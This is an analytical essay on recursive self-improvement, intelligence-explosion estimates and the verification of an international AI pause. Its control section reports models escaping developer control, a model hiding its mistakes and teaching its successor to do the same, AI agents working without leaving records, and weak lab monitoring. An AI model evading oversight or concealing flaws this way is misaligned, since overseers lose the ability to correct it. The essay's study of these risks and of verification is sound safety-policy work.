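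Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That is the most relevant kind of AI, but the estimate may be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the data come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have needed the extra chips. The paper also gives reasons why estimates of *r* might be too low, such as that most leave out improvements made after the main training run. Its co-authors include Anthropic's Clark and OpenAI's Pachocki, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have no frontier lab to promote.

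Tadepalli, who works at the research centre GovAI, has a more basic objection to the usual model, which treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one brilliant one. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research a given amount of compute produces on tasks AI can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all).

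An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, research would have to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. Capability gains alone would let AI do more tasks, but the company would have to spread the same chips over them and would gain no AI labour. Tadepalli finds that capability has probably been improving fast enough, with returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1.

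Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives the figure of 1.07. When Tadepalli simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and describe past AI development. But the simulations do show that efficiency growth is the number most worth measuring, since an explosion occurred in none of the combinations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

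### How fast it could get

Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

This calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With the same *r* but without the extra gain, reaching ten times the pace would take about two years, which is still very fast.

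Full automation could still be harmful if *r* were below 1, because progress would eventually slow, but from a much higher starting speed. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, all thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Overall, they think there is about a 60% chance that a company with such AI would make more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten.

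Those odds apply only once AI can do all the research. They also assume that nobody stops to understand what is happening or to check that the AI is safe, so they don't account for the pause that Anthropic wants to make possible.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

The most serious objection is that AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If a company had millions of AI researchers but no new chips, their experiments might just wait a long time to run.

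Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the economic argument that limited computing power would constrain the acceleration. In American manufacturing, extra workers can only partly make up for a lack of machines. If AI research worked the same way, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. Other economic estimates of this limit range from 2 to 100 times.

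Forethought thinks the real limit is probably above 30, for several reasons. Factories have hired more workers, but never workers who kept getting smarter and faster. More efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. And over the past decade, the biggest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer experiments of that size now, yet progress hasn't slowed. Forethought still gives only a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could bring gains equal to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

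Even at the sceptics' figure of six times today's speed, a company would make a year's progress every two months. The pace would level off, so it wouldn't be an explosion, but governments would struggle to keep up.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily researchers and chips could replace each other, based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had divided their spending between the two. A result of 0 means not at all, and a result above 1 means fairly easily. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but about zero when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its newest models. In the second case, extra researchers would be useless without extra chips.

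They had only 27 observations. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second result badly wrong. Their study doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that the argument depends on whether small experiments can reveal what will work in the largest models. If they can, a shortage of chips is much less of a problem.

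The time each generation of AI takes to produce the next could also limit acceleration, and Ord points out that most models of an explosion ignore it. If that time can't fall below some minimum, progress can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is, although it could still grow faster than exponentially. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, but companies can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. The compulsory wait that Amodei has proposed would set a minimum by law.

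### What has happened so far, and what people expect

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the evidence after AI company employees published their July statement about pacing. It found good support for the claim that AI is rapidly taking over AI research, but much less for any particular forecast of how much this would speed up progress. Full automation might only keep the current trend going. As of August, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up, though Anthropic's own tests did.

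METR's October finding that progress had roughly doubled doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch's, because METR was studying one company and had access to its unreleased models. But a one-off gain would also produce a faster year. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, makes the same point about gains that last only a few generations. In July, two METR researchers summarised a paper they had written with seven other economists. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) concludes that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and the researchers could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

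The Institute for Progress thinks this uncertainty justifies preparing to slow down, but not slowing down yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides. They want governments to set thresholds in advance and, if AI research crosses one, to encourage companies to move people and chips to safety work or to spreading the AI they already have.

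Forecasters disagree about the dates, and about what they are forecasting:

- **Jack Clark**'s May estimate of 60% or more was for an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Clark told Axios that people could ask such a system to "make a better version of yourself" and it would do the rest.
- **Ege Erdil**, who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, gave about a 20% chance on 27 November that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the discussion as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.
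- **Dwarkesh Patel** announced a change of mind on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Clark and Erdil disagree less than it seems from their percentages. A model could train its successor without any help but no faster than people had. Clark would then be right, and there would be no intelligence explosion. Erdil's view has also changed a lot. In 2025, Erdil and a colleague didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible, according to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

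The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel changed his mind. That progress is a better guide to how well AI will speed up code than to how well it will choose what to study.

An intelligence explosion would look more likely if the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability started falling much faster while a company's supply of research chips barely grew. If the company's AI labour grew tenfold but efficiency improved no faster than before, a one-off gain would look more likely. A company could also test directly how much a shortage of chips slows research by giving similar teams the same AI help but different amounts of compute. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence so far is shakier than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve on it.

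### How people could lose control

Anthropic doesn't explain step by step how rare misbehaviour could compound as models build their successors, but it could happen through training and testing. A model that builds its successor would choose the training data, write the tests and interpret the results. If it tended to hide its mistakes, it might teach its successor to do the same and fail to test for it. The successor would then build the next model, and people might not notice the flaw while they could still fix it.

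Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 100,000. If such failures become 50% more common with each generation, the rate after ten generations is about one in 1,700. If people and their tools halve the rate each generation instead, it falls to about one in 100 million. Neither Anthropic nor Chan and colleagues estimate which is closer to the truth.

The number of automated researchers matters as well as the rate. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models. The thousands of human researchers at frontier companies could check only a tiny sample of the work. They would also get less practice at doing it themselves, which would make them worse at spotting problems. By August, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research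 and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

Other AI systems could do the checking, but Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to make this reliable. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

Anthropic's more hopeful possibility was that models would solve the alignment problem themselves, or halt development if they couldn't. The first is plausible, since AI agents have already beaten human researchers on one safety problem, although their method didn't carry over well to large models. But it works only if the models doing the research are already trustworthy or people can check their answers. Relying on a model to halt development is riskier, because it would have to overrule a company that wanted to continue, and a model willing to do that might also do it for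 bad reasons.

### The evidence on control so far

OpenAI's security incident in the summer of 2026 showed that models can already escape their developer's control for a time, but the June essay is about a loss of control that people can't reverse.

Anthropic rated the danger slightly higher in August 2026 than in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk from misalignment as low.

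METR reviewed that rating and published its conclusions on 20 October. Its best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

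This is worrying for anyone who expects AI to keep improving, because improvement will remove the main reason for the low rating. METR's agreement also covers only part of the danger. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, METR reviewed the 186-page report's section on misalignment, and the report treats automated research as a separate threat.

Other details in the risk report support METR's doubts about monitoring. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses a case in which Anthropic left agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. He also discusses training that put pressure on what models wrote in their reasoning, a practice OpenAI tries to avoid.

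OpenAI is no more confident. It admitted in September that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", Kahn reported. Pachocki expected doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. If companies slowed down whenever they lost confidence in their monitoring, weaker control would limit the acceleration. But they would have to notice that control had weakened and then give up some of their lead, and METR's review casts doubt on whether Anthropic would notice.

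On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

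OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

Unlike outsiders, employees can examine the models, and they have money at stake in their companies' success, so their fears deserve some weight, even though "many" is vague. These fears are better evidence that current models are hard to control than that future ones would be impossible to control.

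There would be less reason to worry if outside evaluators with full access found serious misbehaviour becoming rarer over several generations while AI did more of the research. Fewer reported incidents wouldn't be enough, because models might have become better at hiding them. A company could test this by planting a flaw in a small model, having that model train a successor, and asking evaluators who didn't know about the flaw to find it. If they kept missing it, clean test results from the company's real models would be very weak evidence of safety.

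## How a pause would work and whether it could be verified

A joint pause would need written terms and a way to check that everyone kept to them. In June, Anthropic did not specify which labs and countries would stop, under what shared conditions, how each would prove it had stopped, what would trigger and lift the pause, or who would adjudicate. Others have published proposals that fill these gaps.

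### Terms for a pause

Anthropic wrote about an agreement between labs, but most of the detailed proposals are for agreements between governments, including MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments are the better choice because OpenAI can't send inspectors into a Chinese data centre or demand a chip factory's sales records. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that China and the NATO countries sign, and that some countries much less able to build frontier AI may not.

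The simplest way to hold everyone to the same conditions is to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Researchers measure this in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes four proposals with such caps. The strictest, MIRI's draft, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, while the two loosest would set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, so the looser caps would let a developer use about twice as much computing power as xAI did.

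Even a strict cap wouldn't be a full pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that models would keep improving under it, because developers would find better training data and algorithms. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to check.

The trigger for a pause has had less attention. The Institute for Progress wants governments to choose thresholds for automated research in advance. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. A trigger based on AI's abilities needs a test that both governments trust, but each would suspect the other of withholding its best model.

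A pause could end in at least three ways. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests raising the cap in steps as governments meet agreed conditions. Governments could instead wait for scientists to agree that it is safe to continue, as the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2025. Or they could set an end date, which is the easiest rule to apply but might end the pause before anyone has solved the problem that justified it.

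Scher, who works at MIRI, suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. Scher also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any member country and gives the host no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so nobody knows whether a powerful country would comply.

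### The size of a frontier training run

Whether inspectors could detect a secret training run depends on how much equipment it needs. A run as large as Grok 4's would take 5×10^26 operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, sustains about 4×10^14 operations a second in training, so a developer would need about 145,000 H100s to finish the run in 100 days.

Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the whole site would draw about 200 megawatts, enough for more than 150,000 American homes. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar power use per chip, at about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. At $40,000 each, the price given in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips alone would cost $5.8 billion.

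The same arithmetic gives the equipment needed to break each cap in 100 days:

| Size of run (operations) | H100s for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's cap) | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 (the next strictest cap) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 5×10^26 (Grok 4) | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |
| 10^27 (the two loosest caps) | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A strict cap on training runs would slow AI more than a loose one, but it would be much harder to police because a cheat could break it with a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. A loose cap would permit runs larger than any known one.

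Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and newer training runs are probably larger. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would need about 720,000 H100s for 100 days, and a gigawatt of power. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is roughly that size and could do a Grok 4-sized run in three weeks.

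By November, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If Colossus 2 is at least as large as the New Carlisle site, Horinger has the equivalent of at least 49,000 H100s and could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in ten months or less. An inspector therefore couldn't ignore a site just because it was small by American standards.

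A patient cheat could use fewer chips. About 40,000 H100s would finish the same run in a year. The cheat could also divide the chips between sites, as legitimate developers might do to build larger models, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what each size of site looks like from outside:

| H100s per site | Power per site | Sites for a Grok 4-sized run in 100 days | What is visible |
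|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 15 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 145 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 1,450 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Running a single training job across 15 sites is a serious engineering problem, and running it across 1,450 containers would be far harder. But the computing needed shrinks over time. Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After four years, a cheat could build a model as good as Grok 4 with about 9,000 H100s instead of 145,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that the work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. With both trends, the electrical power needed would fall from 200 megawatts to under 10 in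 less than three years. A real violation would be larger than this, because a cheat would want to beat the paused frontier rather than match an old model, but it would shrink in the same way.

### Finding hidden chips

Anthropic distinguishes verification from detectability, a lower standard that only requires being able to notice a breach. Hidden data centres are mainly a detectability problem, because inspectors can't check a site they don't know about.

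The most promising approach is to track chips from the factory. A United Nations brief (2025) lists two advantages of monitoring compute: it is measurable, and only a few companies have much of it. Chip production is even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips. Only three companies make the fast memory the chips need. A registry could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data centre. Governments could shut down any factory that refused to take part.

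A registry wouldn't cover the chips that companies had already sold. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If these were all as powerful as H100s and one country had secretly gathered them, it could do seven training runs the size of Grok 4's at once. That is an upper limit and very unlikely, but it shows why a pause would have to begin with a thorough search for old chips.

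Satellites can help with the search. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers find data centres using news, satellite images and building permits, then estimate each one's computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that agencies could also use infrared cameras to look for heat from chips.

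Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing. Someone trying to hide a site could also put it underground or inside a factory that already gives off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though concealing 100,000 would be difficult.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most offices use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines use electricity in much the same way as data centres, and the US government has identified 137 of them, some as large as 500 megawatts. A site that generated its own electricity wouldn't appear in the grid's records. The MIRI catalogue notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, which would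 be enough for the run in the example.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Most chips are in known data centres, and they could still be used to serve customers during a pause on training. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors would therefore have to check cloud companies and other chip owners as well as the labs that agreed to stop.

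Training can also be quick. Lee (2025) reports that the largest data centre at the time could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. At that rate, a developer would need about a day and a half to reach the scale of GPT-4, which was the limit the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Lee expects one Microsoft site to be more than ten times as fast by the end of 2027. An inspector who visited once a month would probably miss a violation on the scale of GPT-4.

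Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed making the chips keep evidence for inspectors to find later. The system has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights.
2. The developer keeps records of each training run that can prove to an inspector how it produced those weights.
3. Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can collect a large number of unregistered ones.

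Inspectors could then choose chips at random and ask the developer to account for their snapshots. They wouldn't have to check very many. Suppose a country has registered 5 million chips and is secretly using 145,000 of them, about 3%. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one of the secretly used chips. With 200 chips, the chance is more than 99%.

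This works only if the snapshots are genuine, and a government would have months to tamper with chips in its own buildings. Shavit's system also can't catch a chip that isn't registered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes simpler tricks that inspectors would have to watch for, such as hiding chips in secret rooms at a declared data centre or moving them during an inspection to areas the inspectors won't visit again.

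Inspectors could limit the network between chips to make training difficult, rather than try to detect it. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large updates, while a chip answering a customer's question mostly sends and receives text. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each taking up one byte. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one full update. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates every few seconds or minutes.

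Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits of this kind. The main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to compress the updates and send them less often. Scher suggests that an agreement might ban research into decentralised training, because such research would undermine the agreement's checks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines many of these ideas into six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use external equipment: taps that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and spies. Anyone cheating would have to defeat every working layer, and Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own.

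Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, and much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. The draft proposal *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* would fit monitoring equipment to existing data centres, which would save years of waiting for new chips. But it treats secret data centres as out of scope, while acknowledging that they are a very important problem.

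The verification layers that rely on people are closer to ready. A Grok 4-sized project would need many engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them could report it. Scher suggests modelling rewards on the American securities regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower in an authoritarian country might value asylum for their family more than money. But some research needs only a small group of people, who could keep it secret if they were loyal.

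### Research that needs few chips

A country could keep to a cap on training while its researchers worked out how to train better models once the pause ended. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. MIRI's draft, the strictest proposal, would require monitoring only for clusters of more than 16 H100s, so it would not cover that research unless inspectors could find it another way. Scher considers a cluster of eight effectively undetectable.

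However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important ones bring their full benefit only at scale. Researchers can develop such ideas on a few chips but need many more to learn whether they work at scale, and larger tests are easier to detect. Few people can do this work, probably tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative.

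Scher lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban, including AI systems that review a company's code, full-time auditors and sting operations. Several would be very intrusive. Software that records everything researchers do on their work computers might be acceptable at a company like OpenAI, but few democracies would want it in every university.

Automated research makes a pause harder to verify. If Chan and colleagues are right about how many automated researchers existing chips could run, a company could run millions of them on chips it already has, without using more electricity or starting a large training run. Satellite images and power readings of the data centre would look the same as when it was serving customers. Limits on the network wouldn't help much either, because automated researchers can work together by exchanging text and code.

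Inspectors would have to check what the models were doing. Scher suggests monitoring their output for banned research, or restricting chips to approved models. But monitoring output could mean reading private conversations, and an approved model good enough to help customers with programming could also help with AI research. A pause on training alone would therefore only partly address the recursive self-improvement that worried Anthropic. The terms would also have to limit how companies use their existing models.

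### Inspectors inside the labs

Anthropic's claim that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" is doubtful for the largest runs. A 200-megawatt data centre needs billions of dollars of chips from a handful of suppliers, a power station's worth of electricity and a great deal of cooling. Researchers already find and measure such sites without secret intelligence. The activity inside a data centre is easier to hide, but inspectors could solve that problem by going in.

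*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) makes the strongest case that a pause doesn't have to wait for new technology. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of how the company used its chips, but couldn't change anything. AI companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes.

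Inspections address some of what satellites and network limits miss. An inspector who can see which jobs use the most computing power can ask what those jobs are for. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and stop the agents from starting training runs on their own. To look for hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips each country had declared, and also check satellite images and electricity records.

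Choussat and Khoja's proposal would expose a company's secrets to a rival country. They argue that rivals already get these secrets through spies, hackers and departing employees, so inspections would change less than people think. They may be right about the spies, but a government seems unlikely to hand over secrets voluntarily because it expects to lose them anyway. Anthropic itself has spent much of 2026 asking Washington to stop Chinese companies from copying its models.

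The inspectors would also depend on what the companies' own monitoring had recorded, and METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. If an AI agent found a way to work without leaving a record, the company and the inspectors might both miss it.

With today's technology, inspectors with full access could probably catch a large training run at a known company. They would have much more trouble proving that no hidden project existed, or that a few people weren't testing ideas on eight chips. A pause could still work despite some small violations if they took a long time to add up to a dangerous model, but not if a cluster of 50,000 H100s stayed hidden for a year.

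### The comparison with the missile treaty

Anthropic's example of a successful verification system is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet.

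Each country first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases. Inspectors visited the bases to check the list, watched crews destroy the missiles, and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. They could also make a limited number of short-notice visits each year. Each country kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories around the clock.

The Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk still made a legal missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to look inside the containers as they left. Inspectors at a data centre would have a similar problem because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, but nobody has yet built a reliable equivalent of the X-ray machine.

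In other ways, the missile ban was much easier to verify. Each missile was a large object with a single purpose, and because the treaty banned the whole class, finding even one would have proved a violation. A country also had to test a new missile in the open, where radar and satellites could follow it. A training run happens indoors and produces a file that someone can copy in minutes, so inspectors could never be sure they had destroyed every copy of a forbidden model.

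The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability, with countries competing over chips, factories and talent. That is a good reason not to count AI models, but a weaker objection to counting chips, which are physical objects made in very few factories.

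Favaro and Clark wrote that systems like this one took decades to build. The treaty took about six years to negotiate, from 1981 to 1987, including a Soviet walkout of more than a year. But the two countries had been watching each other by satellite since the 1960s, and in 1972 they had agreed not to interfere with that monitoring. "Decades" is fair if it includes this earlier work. A system for AI could build on the satellites and the good deal of inspection experience that governments already have.

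The treaty's end is less encouraging. Its inspections stopped in 2001, as the two sides had agreed. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American intelligence officials said Russia had disguised the programme by combining two kinds of tests that were each legal. The treaty had a commission where the two sides could discuss complaints, but nobody had the authority to settle them. The United States withdrew in 2019. This shows why Anthropic was right to ask who would settle disputes over a pause, though even a good judge couldn't have forced either country to comply with the treaty.

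Choussat and Khoja mention another precedent, the inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases. These continued for many years under later treaties, even when relations were poor. The inspections are a closer match for whole-lab inspection because each side kept its weapons and let the other look at them.

### How long a pause could last

A pause that inspectors can verify in its first month may be impossible to sustain after two years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why, using a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. As the chips accumulate, either country could make faster progress if it secretly started again, leaving the other less time to notice and respond.

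In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years of growth, each country would have 16 times as much computing power, and catching up would take less than six months. Closer monitoring could make up for the lost time, but it costs more. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gained from the pause. The pause could last almost 32 months if monitoring were half as expensive, but it wouldn't be worth starting if monitoring were twice as expensive.

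These dates come from assumed costs and benefits, so they aren't forecasts. But any pause that let countries keep adding chips would face the same pressure. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, much longer than Gan's example could support even if monitoring cost half as much. Gan finds that joint, verified safety research would help by making the pause more valuable to both sides and cheating less tempting.

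Under the model, another remedy would be for countries to stop adding chips, so that a cheat wouldn't gain speed in this way as the pause went on. MIRI's draft includes limits on chip production, as does one other proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed. But such limits would affect everyone who uses AI and would go much further than Anthropic's request.

### What has happened since June

The firmest commitment in Anthropic's June essay was its promise of research and meetings on how to make a pause work. Six months later, neither published research on verification nor an account of the meetings is easy to find. The Institute may have held some of the meetings privately, and such research can take longer than six months.

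In September, Anthropic gave outside evaluators, including METR, permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). If the arrangement works, it will show how much an inspector can learn inside a frontier lab, although METR is far less threatening to a lab than inspectors from a rival government would be.

IFP wants the American government's AI testing office, CAISI, to lead a group with industry that would build and test verification equipment, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a data centre where inspectors could verify every use. Under its plan, intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without anyone's cooperation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) similarly argues that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

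Much of this could start before any government agrees to a pause. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies volunteer for pilot programmes and let experts try to cheat the equipment. Anthropic could run such a pilot in some of the data centres it uses, and its rivals could check the results.

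## Whether one company's slowdown helps or backfires

Until a joint pause can be verified, a company that wants to slow down has to start alone. Anthropic argued in June that slowing down alone "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause, because it changes who leads without starting a wider deliberation. It also argued that this could backfire if "the least cautious actors" caught up. Some critics think a company should stop anyway on moral grounds, but Anthropic's argument is about consequences, and parts of it are testable.

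### When a lone pause would backfire

A pause by one company does harm only if its rivals are close behind, they are less careful, and the pause does little to change what they do.

Rivals are probably close. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which limits what a lone pause can achieve. If Anthropic is three months ahead and stops for two years, a rival reaches the same point three months later and carries on. The pause delays dangerous AI by about three months, and extending it adds nothing. The delay might be a little longer because rivals would have less to copy from the leader. But a six-week pause would leave Anthropic still in front.

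It is less clear that the rivals are less careful. Anthropic did not say in June who "the least cautious actors" were. OpenAI is one of the companies close behind, and its agents caused the worst known incident of the year, but it has paused training twice since then. Losing the lead to OpenAI would matter less than losing it to a company that had never paused. A reckless developer a year behind would catch up only if the pause was long.

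Roger Dearnaley illustrated the case against stopping alone with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's latest delay. In his example, a company thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly itself, and about 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone looks like a bad bet for that company.

That changes if stopping might lead the others to slow down too. If a joint slowdown had a 95% chance of going well, stopping alone would be worth it once it had more than a 57% chance of leading to one (0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8). This threshold is high, but it depends heavily on the 20-point gap between the company and its rivals, which is the company's own estimate. A company that thought its rivals were just as careful would lose nothing by stopping.

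### A two-player example

The July statement by AI company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. A simple game shows where the pressure comes from. Companies A and B each choose to pause or race, and the numbers give the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
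| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2, although each would have gotten 4 if both had paused.

Suppose the companies have agreed to pause, and that cheating is caught with probability *d*, after which both resume racing. A company that cheats gets 5 if it escapes notice and 2 if it is caught, for an average of 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*. If its rival pauses, a company does at least as well by pausing when 5 − 3*d* is at most 4. That requires *d* to be at least one third, so a fairly poor inspection system could be enough.

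Even with good inspectors, though, two companies that expect each other to race will both race, because each does best by racing if the other does. Besides inspectors, they need an agreement or some other reason to expect each other to pause.

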